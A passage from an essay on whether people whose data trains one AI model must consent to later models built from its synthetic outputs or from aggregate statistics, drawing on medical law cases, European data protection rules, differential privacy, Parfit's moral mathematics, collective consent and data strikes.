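A thief who steals one euro from each of 300,000 people and buys a house with the money owes each victim a euro, even though he could have bought the house without any one of those euros. No single victim should be able to decide who lives there, though together they might well claim the house. The reply therefore supports a claim to a small share, or a claim by the group, but not the individual right of permission that the argument was meant to establish for Ana.

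### The argument that there is nothing to waive

Model B's developer could argue in the opposite direction:

1. Consent waives a claim that a person holds against certain acts.
2. Where data is concerned, Ana's claims are against acts done with her own data.
3. Making Model B involves no act done with her data.
4. Therefore, she has no claim to waive, and the developer does not need her consent.

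Some writers want consent to do more than waive a claim. Whitney and Norman describe it as the most direct way for people to take part in decisions about the models that affect them, even if people usually take part only by complaining afterwards. A patient might want a voice in those decisions whether or not she has a claim to waive. But a vote or a committee seat can give her one without requiring every contributor to agree. Calling such arrangements consent misleadingly suggests that each person could refuse on their own.

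The second premise leaves out claims that have little to do with data. An actor has a claim against a company that makes a synthetic copy of his voice endorse a politician, and he would still have one if the company had made the copy by hiring an impressionist. Whitney and Norman also cite the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who points out that data about some people lets companies make predictions about others who share a feature with them. An insurer could use Model B to treat everyone with Ana's illness worse.

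The developer can accept all this. These claims are about how people use a finished model, and a patient who never posted anything has the same claim against the insurer as Ana. These claims don't show that the people whose posts trained Model A must consent to the training of Model B.

The third premise is the weakest. It is false if the artificial questions repeat details of Ana's history, which can happen unnoticed. Even if they don't, the premise can mislead because it covers only the last step. Suppose a developer wants to use the forum but expects the members to refuse. The developer pays the company to train Model A on their posts, generate artificial questions and then delete Model A. Each firm does only part of the work, but both are carrying out a single plan to use Ana's data. If she had a claim against training a product on her posts, splitting the work between two firms should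 not remove it.

This objection doesn't help Ana if there was no such plan. A developer who finds the artificial questions, which contain no details about her, on a public website two years later has done nothing with her data. Here the second argument seems right, and any remaining complaint is against the company.

### Cells, prescriptions and faces

In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking her permission to use them in research. The cells, known as HeLa, became the first human cell line to keep dividing indefinitely in a laboratory. Researchers have used them ever since, including in early tests of the polio vaccine.

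Every HeLa cell carries a version of Lacks's genome, so the cell line resembles a model that has memorised someone's data. The polio vaccine is more like Model B, because research on her cells helped to produce it but it contained nothing of hers. Few people would say that each vaccination required her family's permission, and this counts strongly against the broad version of the second premise in Ana's argument.

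The family did gain some control over genetic information about them. In 2013, scientists published the HeLa genome without asking the family, and withdrew it after protests. The US National Institutes of Health then agreed to give family members seats on the group that reviews requests for HeLa genome data. This arrangement fits the idea that consent follows a person's data. In 2023, Lacks's estate settled a lawsuit against Thermo Fisher Scientific over its profits from HeLa cells, on confidential terms. That case fits the narrower duty to make amends for what was gained.

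In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California considered whether a patient's rights extend to a product derived from his body. John Moore's doctor, David Golde, had Moore's spleen removed in 1976 to treat his leukaemia. Moore alleged that Golde had arranged before the operation to use parts of the spleen for research and did not tell him. Golde kept calling Moore back from Seattle to Los Angeles for samples until 1983. By then, Golde had developed a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, and the university had applied for a patent. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

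The court ruled that these allegations, if true, allowed Moore to sue Golde for failing to disclose his research and financial interests before obtaining consent. It rejected the claim of conversion, the wrongful use of someone else's property. The majority regarded the patented cell line as distinct from the cells taken from Moore's body, and worried about making researchers liable for using samples whose history they did not know. The valuable proteins the cells produced are also the same in everyone, much like the general patterns a model learns from many patients.

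The university, its researcher and the companies were not Moore's doctors, so they had no duty of their own to obtain his consent. They could be liable for the lack of consent only through their connection with Golde. This supports the argument that there is nothing to waive with respect to later developers.

But the ruling also shows how consent can extend to a derived product. The court reasoned that a doctor who has no research plans when he recommends an operation does not harm the patient's medical interests by studying the cells later. If he already has such plans, they may affect his advice, so the patient needs to know about them. By the same reasoning, a company asking for Ana's posts should tell her if it already intends to have Model A write training data for other models. The parallel is imperfect because Golde's duty came from being Moore's doctor, and an AI company has no comparable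 relationship with Ana. The forum's relationship with her is somewhat closer to a doctor's, since it invited her to share her medical history.

*R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics*, an English case from 1999, concerned information with the patients' names removed. Source Informatics wanted to pay pharmacists for records of which drugs each family doctor prescribed, and sell the information to drug companies. The patients had not consented, and the Department of Health advised that the scheme would breach their confidence. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the duty of confidence protected the patients' privacy, which was safe if nobody could identify them, and that they did not own the information on their prescriptions.

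This ruling is the clearest judicial support for the second argument. However, the court was deciding what confidentiality requires, and a patient might have objected to helping drug companies sell to her doctor even if nobody could learn her name. Under Manson and O'Neill's approach, that objection would raise a separate question about how the data is used. The court also doubted that European data protection law at the time applied to removing identities from data, but the EDPB now takes the opposite view.

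Whitney and Norman report that Microsoft derived the 100,000 artificial faces in its FaceSynthetics dataset from scans of 511 real people, or about 196 faces per scan. The scans include only 30 Black men, and even fewer Black women or Arab, Hispanic or Indian people of either sex. On average, each person scanned supplied 1/511 of the source material, but each Black man supplied 1/30 of the material on Black men. Each of these men is in much the same position as Ana, one of the 40 forum members with her illness.

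A person sitting for a detailed face scan will almost certainly notice, so the scanning team could ask for permission and explain its plans. Under Dougherty's principle, someone who agreed to a scan for making video game characters would probably not have permitted its use to build a face recognition system for the police. The people who built the generator used the scans and needed permission to do so. A developer who later downloads the artificial pictures does not use anyone's scan, unless one of the pictures still resembles a real person closely enough to identify them.

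Whitney and Norman go further and call all such datasets derivative. Even when designers assemble each face from parts, as in a video game, they start from scans of people who then disappear from view. This is a good reason to record where the scans came from and what the people agreed to, but it doesn't show that the 511 people scanned must consent again each time someone trains a model on the pictures.

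### A way around consent or a safeguard

Whitney and Norman mainly argue that synthetic data makes consent harder to enforce. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, relies mostly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its cases about AI training data have usually depended on a lack of proper consent. With synthetic data, a developer can hide where the original data came from, or say that the training set shows nobody who could have consented. This gives the FTC much weaker grounds for acting, including for seeking a model's deletion, a remedy covered in the section on erasure.

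Whitney and Norman's example is Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain whose face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals. They write that the system was trained on footage from cameras in Rite Aid's shops without people's consent. If Rite Aid had used synthetic faces, the FTC could not have objected to how it collected the training data. The FTC would have had to show, as it did in the actual case, that the company used the system unfairly. Whitney and Norman think the FTC succeeded partly because the facts were so bad, and they doubt that the same approach would work in milder cases.

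The EDPB, by contrast, treats synthetic data as a protection. Its draft on scraping suggests synthetic data as an alternative to collecting personal data, and also considers it in the necessity test for legitimate interest, which depends on whether a less intrusive method would work as well. The EDPB thinks companies that scrape the web would "most probably" not be able to rely on consent, because they have no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually can't identify them all.

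In Europe, a developer that scrapes an ordinary hobby forum under legitimate interest doesn't need the members' consent. This weakens the charge that using synthetic data instead circumvents consent. Synthetic data may even help the members, since one fewer company then holds a copy of their posts.

The members still lose the right to object and the weighing of their interests, which apply only while the developer is processing personal data. Whitney and Norman's worry therefore applies more broadly, because synthetic data can remove people's other controls along with their consent. The scraping draft recommends synthetic data but doesn't address how the model that generates it was trained. A better rule would count synthetic data as a safeguard only if its maker had obtained the original data lawfully. Otherwise, one company could obtain that data unlawfully, and a second company using the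 synthetic data would get credit for avoiding personal data.

Ana's case also differs from the hobby forum because her posts are about her health. The EDPB allows some leeway for sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident, but the scraper has to filter such data out and should exclude certain kinds of site that inherently contain it. A company that deliberately copies a patient forum can hardly say that it collected health data by accident, so it would have to meet one of the Article 9 conditions. If Ana had not manifestly made the information public, perhaps because members could reasonably think that only other patients read the forum, explicit consent might be the only realistic option. Replacing the posts with Model A's text would then avoid a real requirement, as Whitney and Norman fear.

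India's data protection law relies more on consent than the GDPR does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the law has no ground like legitimate interest, only a closed list of uses that don't need consent. A company that wants to train a model on its customers' data beyond what they agreed to must ask them again, anonymise the data or give up the idea. The law also exempts data that people have made public themselves, so it would probably protect Ana's posts less than the GDPR does.

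Whitney and Norman don't want to ban synthetic data, and suggest that communities could make their own. The members of Ana's forum could, for example, write or approve invented patient histories and decide who may train models on them. They would then be consenting to the use of something they can understand and inspect, rather than to whatever Model A might write.

### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

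Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can agree to the first use of their data for training but can't meaningfully agree to everything a model might later produce. They identify three problems. The scope problem is that a generative model has too many possible outputs for anyone to describe in advance. The temporality problem is that training has lasting effects, so withdrawing consent later changes little. The autonomy trap is that people who agree now may help build systems that later restrict their choices, such as a lending model trained on their records and then used to refuse them credit.

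The term "consent decay" describes how the connection between the original permission and each new use weakens when a model's outputs become training data for later models. Ana's case fits closely, since each new model would be one step further from any permission she gave for Model A.

Their argument is convincing as a criticism of forms that ask people to accept "AI training" in general, but less so if it means that consent to something unpredictable is never valid. A writer who publishes a novel can't foresee what readers will do with its ideas, and a patient who joins a drug trial accepts risks that nobody yet knows. On Thomson's account, ignorance invalidates consent only if the person asking for consent is at fault for that ignorance. A company would be at fault if it hid its plans or didn't bother to find out whether Model A repeats personal histories, but not if it merely failed to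 predict every answer the model gives.

The GDPR is stricter than Thomson because it requires consent to be specific and informed. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that consent to generative AI can meet that standard when even developers can't explain a model's outputs. A company could get closer to the standard by naming purposes and recipients. For example, it could ask Ana to let it train Model A on her data and use the text Model A generates for medical models but not for insurance. She would know which kinds of use she was permitting without knowing each output.

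The chapter's most persuasive example is an actor who records his voice for audiobooks and later hears a synthetic version of it making hateful remarks. The company that imitates him commits a new act against him, which his agreement to the recordings never covered. Model B's general advice on numb hands, by contrast, doesn't imitate anyone. If Model B began writing in Ana's recognisable style under her nickname, she would have a similar complaint, whatever she had agreed to about training.

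Consent decay also needs a qualification, because Ana's claim depends on what passes from Model A to Model B. If details of her history pass on, her claim over them is as strong as ever, even though her permission may no longer cover what people do with them. If only a general pattern passes on, she may have no claim left for her permission to cover. Under Dougherty's principle, revoking consent similarly removes later acts from the scope of her permission, so the company could not train a new model on her posts, but the earlier training would not become wrong.

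Since individuals can't negotiate with every developer, some proposals would let a group decide. Pistilli and Trevelin mention agreements between the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two voice companies, which let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a hypothetical assembly of citizens, convened by a data protection authority, that decides whether companies may train AI on images people have uploaded. Before deciding, the members question the companies about their methods and the likely outputs. Unlike Ana when faced with a tick box, an assembly would have time to understand a chain of models. But it could not waive her personal claims unless she had given it that power, and some members of her forum might reject its decision.

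### Companies that forbid training on their outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all included contract terms that restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic's complaint about developers who used fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, described in the first section, relied partly on such terms. Critics say AI companies apply a double standard when they train on other people's writing without permission but object to others training on their models' outputs.

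The companies can reply that the two cases differ. A customer who accepts the terms makes a promise, which in Thomson's scheme is the reverse of consent. The customer gives up the freedom to train on the outputs, and the company gains a claim. Nobody who copied Ana's posts had promised her anything. The company can therefore enforce its terms without believing that people in general have a right to control what others learn from their work.

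This defence answers the charge of contradiction, but it also commits the companies to respecting other people's terms. If Ana's forum required visitors to agree not to scrape it, and the company that built Model A clicked "accept" and scraped it anyway, the company broke the forum's terms while forbidding its own customers to break its terms. Even when a site's terms are not legally binding, for instance because visitors never had to accept them, a company that ignores them can't easily complain on moral grounds when others ignore its own.

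Companies also often complain that competitors who distill their models are free-riding on their investment. The contract reply doesn't support this complaint, because the complaint doesn't depend on a promise. If benefiting from someone's work without permission is wrong in itself, the forum's members could make the same complaint about Model A. A company could answer that distillation copies the abilities of a single expensive product, while Ana's posts are a tiny part of a huge collection. That answer distinguishes the company from Ana alone, but it works less well against the whole forum or all the writers whose text trained the model.

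In practice, the two sides differ mostly in bargaining power. The company can require an account to use its model and refuse anyone who won't accept the terms. Ana could get a similar promise only if the forum closed its pages to the public, which would also shut out newly diagnosed patients looking for help.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose a customer publishes thousands of Claude's answers, and a developer who never had an account trains a model on them. That developer has no contract with Anthropic, so unless some other law applies, such as copyright or trade secret law, Anthropic has no better claim over the new model than Ana has over Model B.

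## Aggregate statistics: what one refusal can change

If Ana had asked the forum to leave her out of its table, each count in the row for her illness would have changed by at most one. Model C learned only from the table, so it would probably have been almost the same. This is normal for a statistic, since a figure that one person could change a lot would be little use for describing the group. But it also makes the purpose of asking for her consent to the table unclear.

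### A limit on one person's effect

Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data makes little difference. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it for a procedure K that involves some randomness. K is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's row, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

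Let D be the forum's data with Ana's included and D′ the same data without hers. With ε = 0.1, including her data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, or about 1.105. The rule also applies with D and D′ swapped, which limits how far the probability can fall. Suppose an insurer that reads the published table would have a 20 per cent chance of refusing Ana cover if her data were left out. If her data is included, the chance must be between 18.1 and 22.1 per cent.

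The forum could meet this standard for a single count by adding random noise. In the usual method, the probability of a given amount of noise is proportional to e^(−|noise|/b), where b sets the typical size of the noise. Leaving Ana out lowers the count by one, which changes the probability of publishing any particular figure by a factor of at most e^(1/b). If b is 10, that limit is e^0.1, and the published count is off by 10 on average.

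An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 13,000, but it makes a count of 13 useless. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Differential Privacy* class list this among the method's unsolved problems, because the method hides the contribution of small groups by design. The forum could choose ε = 1, which cuts the average noise to 1 but lets Ana's data make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, so a developer who advertises "differential privacy" at that level promises Ana very little. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question. The ε values of separate releases add up, so ten tables published at ε = 0.1 each give the same overall guarantee as one at ε = 1.

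The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. Each person removed multiplies the factor by e^ε, so for k people it is e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, the factor for the 40 members with Ana's illness is e^4, or about 55. For 100 people it is e^10, or about 22,000. Since a probability can't exceed 1, that bound doesn't limit how likely a result can be with those 100 people included if it had more than a 1 in 22,000 chance without them. A hundred people who refuse together could therefore make a likely finding disappear, even though none of them could change much alone.

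Anything later computed from a private result keeps the same guarantee. Suppose Model C's developer trains only on the forum's noisy table, and let T be any set of models that the training might produce. Model C is in T exactly when training turns the table into a model in T. Ana's data can change the probability of getting such a table by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can change the probability that Model C is in T by at most the same factor. If training involves chance, this limit holds for each possible sequence of random numbers, and therefore for the average over them. It also holds for a model distilled from Model C, and for any model after that, provided nobody goes back to the forum for more of her data.

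For derived models, this means a developer can know in advance, without retraining any model, that Ana's refusal would have changed almost nothing. The same guarantee that protects her from the effects of taking part also removes any power she might have had by refusing.

### The smoker's premium

Dwork illustrates the limits of this protection with the example of Mary, a smoker. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not her records were in the study, so Dwork attributes the harm to the finding and not to her participation. The finding also helps Mary, because it leads her to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy aims to limit any harm she suffers from the study to harm that comes from its conclusions.

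A different definition of privacy would compare what people could learn about Mary before the study with what they could learn afterwards. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) rejects that comparison, which would count all new knowledge, including the link between smoking and cancer, as a violation. Comparing the results with and without Mary's data, as the EDPB's draft inference test does, avoids this problem.

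*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) defended this position in a dispute over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau planned to add noise to its figures to make them differentially private. Kenny and colleagues had tested how well census data, combined with surnames and addresses, predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were as accurate with the noisy data as with the 2010 figures, which they took as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

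Bun and colleagues, who include Dwork, replied that the system had worked as intended. The prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity in the population. If a voter moves across the country or changes her name, the prediction changes, although her census record does not. They write that to call such an inference a violation is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

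Bun and colleagues explain convincingly what a statistical agency owes each person who fills in a form. An agency that promised to prevent all inferences could publish nothing useful. But people may still have a complaint when an insurer uses the inference. A voter whose ethnicity a company guesses correctly may suffer discrimination, whether or not the guess relied on her record. Bun and colleagues settle only whether the census breached her confidentiality.

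A finding is also harder to separate from any one person's participation when the illness is rare. Millions of people smoke, so researchers can establish that smoking causes cancer without any particular smoker's data. But a finding about Ana's illness may come close to describing the 40 members who have it.

### What other people's data reveals

In Mary's case, the people who took part in the study affected someone who perhaps did not. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something about themselves make the choice for everyone who resembles them. Their example is Target, a US retailer that wanted to know which customers were pregnant. It studied what the small number of customers on its baby shower registry typically bought, then looked for the same pattern among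 its other customers. Those customers had told Target nothing about a pregnancy, and staying off the registry could not prevent the inference.

Barocas and Nissenbaum add that a refusal loses value as the people who consent become more representative of everyone else. Suppose, for example, that a third of 10,000 patients have a symptom. If all of them share their data, the standard error, which measures the likely error from having only a sample of patients, is about 0.5 percentage points. If 9,000 refuse and the remaining 1,000 are typical, it is 1.5 points, a difference an insurer would probably not care about.

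Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that the law concentrates on what she calls vertical relationships, between a company and the people it collects data from, and overlooks the horizontal relationships that data creates between people who share some feature. In her invented example, a company trains a system to recognise gang tattoos. Adam, a former gang member, uploads pictures of his tattoos because he wants to help identify other members. The police then use the system to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Stronger consent rights for Adam would not help Ben, since Adam would still consent.

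Economists usually call the effect on Ben an externality, a harm that a transaction causes to somebody outside it. Viljoen accepts the description but thinks it makes the effect sound accidental. A factory owner would eliminate pollution if doing so were free, whereas a company that buys data about Adam is often paying precisely for what it reveals about people like Ben.

She also objects to treating everyone outside the transaction alike. In another of her examples, Alice installs a video doorbell and shares its alerts with the neighbourhood and the local police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, appear in the footage without having agreed to it, but an alert is more likely to lead to violence against Cara. Paying Alice more for her data or giving her a clearer consent form would not reduce that risk.

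*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how the same effect distorts the price of data. Its simplest example has one platform and two users. Full information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values privacy at 0.5 and the second at some amount v. Suppose the first user is Marek, another patient, and the second is Ana, with v = 2 and a correlation of 0.9 between their data.

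If only Marek sells, his data removes 81 per cent (0.9²) of the platform's uncertainty about Ana, measured as variance. Selling her data would then reveal only the other 19 per cent, so she would accept 0.19 × 2, or 0.38. Her sale puts Marek in the same position, so he would accept 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.10. The platform pays about 0.48 in total for information worth 2. Marek and Ana together lose privacy worth 2.5, so the three are 0.5 worse off overall than if nobody had sold.

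As the correlation approaches 1, both prices fall almost to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and that shutting down a data market can leave people better off. Their result depends on how much people value privacy. If Ana valued her privacy at less than 1, selling would be efficient, although the platform would still take most of the gain.

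In this model, people can value their privacy and still readily give their data away, so their readiness to share is weak evidence for companies' claim that they care little about privacy. In the example, Ana accepts 0.38 for privacy she values at 2 because most of it has already gone. *Can We Have Too Much Data*, a VoxEU column by the same economists, concludes that sharing decisions do not reveal the true value of privacy when other people's data has already exposed the user. If Ana ticked a box under those conditions, her agreement would be genuine but would show very little about what she wanted.

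The economists propose that a trusted intermediary process people's data before a platform receives it and remove whatever predicts things about people who have not agreed to share. This might work for a music service. On a patient forum, however, the part of Ana's data that predicts other patients' symptoms is the medically useful part, so removing it would defeat the purpose of the table.

### The argument that her permission is pointless

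These findings suggest an argument against asking Ana at all:

1. If Ana refuses, Model C will be practically the same.
2. A person's permission matters only where refusing it could change something.
3. Therefore, Ana's permission for Model C does not matter.

The first premise is true by design if the forum uses differential privacy with a small ε. It is less certain for an ordinary table. Suppose 40 members, including Ana, have her illness, and the forum publishes a row only if it includes at least 36 members. Her refusal alone would leave the row in place, but five refusals would remove it. If each of the other 39 members has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 21 per cent chance that exactly four do. In that case, Ana's decision determines whether Model C learns anything about her illness from the table.

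A tiny chance can matter when the stakes are high enough. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers a US presidential election in which one vote has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result. The better candidate would benefit some two hundred million people, so the expected benefit of voting may still exceed the trouble of doing it. Ana should likewise multiply her small chance of changing a model by the number of patients the model will affect.

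Calling the results "practically the same" also assumes that an effect too small to notice doesn't count morally. Parfit argues against this by imagining a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in a desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. Any water they pour into a cart will be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice once he has had a tenth of a pint. If imperceptible effects didn't count, then after the first hundred people had poured in their water, none of the other 900 would have any reason to add theirs, even though together they could greatly relieve the men's thirst.

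The same reasoning applies to harm. In Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, retold in the New Statesman, a thousand people each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and the victims end up in agony. If a thousand patients' records together let an insurer raise premiums for everyone with their illness, it would be a mistake to say that none of the records contributed.

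Sometimes one person's contribution makes no difference at all, because the other contributions would have been enough. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, but both act wrongly because they kill him together. On Parfit's account, the group that harms the man is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders. If any one of the dozen posts about frozen fingers would have been enough to teach Model A the description, the group that taught it consists of the twelve members who wrote those posts, including Ana but not a member who wrote only about insurance.

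This definition doesn't always pick out one group. In the table with a minimum of 36 members, any five of the 40 could have removed the row, so there are many smallest groups. Parfit acknowledges the same difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform that needs only four to save a hundred trapped miners.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, denies that these cases show merely belonging to a group matters. In his view, the two killers act wrongly because each one's act tends to cause the death, even though neither act changes whether it happens. That seems the better explanation for data too. Ana has a part in what Model A learned because her posts could have taught it the description, and merely belonging to the forum would not be enough.

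Parfit's arguments therefore cast doubt on the first premise, but they are about what contributors have reason to do. They give Ana a reason to be counted if Model C will help patients, or to refuse if an insurer will use it against them. Neither reason shows that anyone must ask her permission.

Appeals to solidarity or doing one's part may not be enough to justify refusing. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that these appeals make sense only once people can see how an act could help. If pouring in a pint were useless, it would be odd to call it doing one's part to relieve thirst. If the point were only to express concern, holding up a banner would work as well. By the same reasoning, a refusal that could not help change anything would be no better than a post complaining about AI companies. Nefsky thinks an act can help bring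 about a result without making the difference by itself, and Ana could usually claim no more than that if she refused alone.

Ordinary cases count against the second premise, which treats consent as valuable only for the result it produces. An election official who throws away one ballot in a landslide wrongs the voter, even though the result is unaffected. A doctor who examines a sedated patient out of curiosity wrongs the patient, even if the examination does no harm and the patient never finds out. The voter and the patient each had a claim to decide that did not depend on how much their decision would change.

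Philosophers influenced by Kant often express this as a requirement to give people a chance to agree or disagree. *What We Could Rationally Will* (Parfit, 2002) quotes Onora O'Neill, who holds that treating others as persons means leaving them able to consent to or dissent from what someone proposes. A forum that counts Ana's symptoms without telling her fails that requirement, however small her effect on the total.

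Parfit separates this from the question of what people could rationally agree to. He notes that most people would vote for a system that forces everyone, including themselves, to pay taxes. Ana could rationally agree to a count that barely affects her and helps newly diagnosed patients. By that standard, the forum might treat her acceptably without asking for her consent, much as a compulsory census does.

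The second premise is therefore false as a general rule. Even so, if anyone is obliged to ask for Ana's consent, it is the forum that counts her records, not a developer who only reads the published table.

The argument also rests on confusing one refusal with the rule that lets people refuse. That rule can have large effects even when each refusal has almost none. If the forum must ask all 40 members and 30 say no, the row will be much less useful, and the forum will have learned that its members object. Barocas and Nissenbaum give a reason not to rely on such a rule alone. In medicine, a review board judges whether a study is worth its risks before anyone is asked to consent, whereas consent has often been the only check on data collection.

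### Deciding as a group

Members of a group can together change a finding that none of them could change alone, and a finding can harm the group without identifying any member. The best-known dispute over this kind of harm concerns the Havasupai, a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In the early 1990s, members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. Many understood that the research was about diabetes, which was common in the tribe, although the consent form covered the causes of behavioural and medical disorders in general. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia.

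A member of the tribe learned about this in 2003 at a student's doctoral presentation. The tribe and some of its members sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the researchers had exceeded the donors' consent.

Part of the complaint was about individual consent, since people who thought they were helping to fight diabetes had not clearly agreed to research on schizophrenia. The migration research also contradicted the tribe's belief that it originated in the canyon, which affected members who had never given blood. Removing the donors' names would not have answered this objection, and neither would differential privacy, because a finding about a whole people's origins hardly depends on any one sample. One donor's refusal would probably have changed nothing, but the tribe could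 have stopped the research by refusing.

Other Indigenous peoples have made collective permission a formal requirement. The Navajo Nation imposed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) and apply them to information about their communities. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, also include Indigenous peoples' authority to control data about themselves and their lands.

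These rules depend on institutions that exist for other reasons. The Havasupai have a tribal council that can negotiate with a university, and members can challenge its decisions or replace its leaders. Ana's forum has only an owner and some moderators. Its members may live in many countries and know one another only by nicknames, and many patients with her illness have never joined. A site's owner can sell access to its members' posts, as Reddit did when it licensed its content to Google in 2024, but owning the site doesn't make the owner the members' representative. An elected patients' council would have a better claim to speak for the members, and a wider patients' association would have a better claim to speak for everyone with the illness.

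Whitney and Norman cite a scale with five levels of participation. At the lowest level, an organisation tells people how it uses their data. At the higher levels, it consults them, involves them in panels, designs the rules with them through bodies such as data trusts, or lets a board of citizens decide. Only the last level clearly gives a group the power to refuse. Whitney and Norman also point out that these schemes mostly depend on developers choosing to take part, whereas a consent requirement binds developers who would rather not ask for consent.

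Members will disagree whatever form the group takes. Viljoen considers a public water authority in a drought-prone town that records each household's water use so that it can share out supplies fairly. One resident, Cate, objects. Letting her opt out would not address her worry, because the authority could estimate her habits from similar households nearby. If many households opted out, the authority's plans would get worse, and the poorest and driest districts would suffer most. Viljoen concludes that the town should decide democratically about the data collection as a whole. She would judge a private company differently if it collected the same data for profit.

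This is persuasive about the town's water, which residents have to share anyway, but more worrying for a minority whose interests differ from everyone else's. Suppose the forum has 10,000 members and votes to sell its tables to an insurer. Most members have common conditions that the insurer already understands, so they risk little and share the proceeds. The 40 members with Ana's illness could all vote against the sale and still lose, even though most of the new information is about them. Viljoen asks for special concern for minority interests, which here could mean letting the 40 vote separately on their own row.

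A group's refusal and its agreement should also have different effects on members who disagree. If the group votes in favour, it can't waive Ana's own claims unless she gave it that power. She should still be able to keep her records out of the count, which does little harm to the others if few people do it. If the group votes against, a willing member is still free to tell a researcher about her own illness, but the group can reasonably stop her from handing over the whole forum's records, which include other people's.

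A member's freedom to share her data can still defeat the group's decision. If enough members give their data to a company, the company can infer much the same things about those who refused. The group could ask members to promise not to share, but a ban on describing one's own symptoms to outsiders would be a serious restriction, especially for someone looking for treatment.

### Data strikes

A data strike is a coordinated refusal to supply data, intended to make a company change its behaviour. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated such strikes against systems that recommend films and similar products. They found that strikes could make the recommendations noticeably worse, and that organisers would face difficult trade-offs. Each striker withholds only their own data, so nobody needs recognised authority to speak for anyone else. This avoids binding members who disagree,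 but leaves them free to break the strike.

The two-user market shows how a company could exploit that. At the low prices the platform offers, Marek and Ana would both be better off if they held out together, and neither would gain by selling alone. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can steer users to the outcome it prefers. Even without that power, it could pay Marek slightly more than 0.5, the full value of his privacy. Ana would then have little left to protect and would sell for 0.38, so the platform would spend about 0.88 in total on information worth 2.

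For common conditions, a strike has to be almost complete to have much effect on a statistic. If 90 per cent of 10,000 patients withhold their data, 1,000 people's data remain, which is plenty if those people are typical. But patients who strike may well differ from those who don't, and the resulting bias could make the statistic less accurate than the smaller sample alone would.

A group with a rare illness has more power. If 30 of the 40 members with Ana's illness withdrew from the table, the standard error for a symptom that a third of patients have would rise from about 7 percentage points to 15. A company might find it worth negotiating with them. But the people most likely to need Model C's answers about the illness are other patients with it, so the withdrawal would hurt those patients before it hurt the company.

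Withdrawing material that is already public is harder. In 2024, some contributors to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, tried to delete or deface their answers after the site agreed to supply content to OpenAI. The site restored answers and suspended some accounts. A strike on Ana's forum would have a similar limit. Her group could withhold new posts and stay out of next year's table, but the company that trained Model A already has a copy of their old posts.

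## Opting out: whom the objection reaches

Ana has to tell the company to stop using her old posts if she wants to keep them out of its next model. Her rights under the GDPR depend on whether she refuses before the company collects the posts, withdraws consent she gave earlier, or objects to a use that nobody asked her to consent to.

### Refusing, withdrawing and objecting

An advance refusal protects Ana the most, because if the company never collects her posts, nothing from them can pass through Model A to Models B and D. But she would have to refuse before she knew that the company existed, and a developer doesn't have to offer her a way to do so.

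Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent without giving a reason, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal stops only later uses of the data. Ana can use this right only if she once agreed, for example by ticking the forum's box about AI tools for patients.

If the company relies on legitimate interest instead, Ana can object under Article 21, but she needs a reason. She could say that so few people have her illness that someone might recognise her. The company may then answer with compelling grounds of its own. Only an objection to direct marketing is unconditional.

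Her small influence on Model A helps her here. If leaving out her posts would change practically nothing, the company can hardly have a compelling need for them. It would have a better argument if she were one of very few sources on the illness, but then the risk of someone recognising her would also be greater.

### Following the objection down the chain

Suppose the company trains Model A in March and uses it in April to generate the 100,000 questions for Model B's developer. Ana objects in May, and the developer trains Model B in June.

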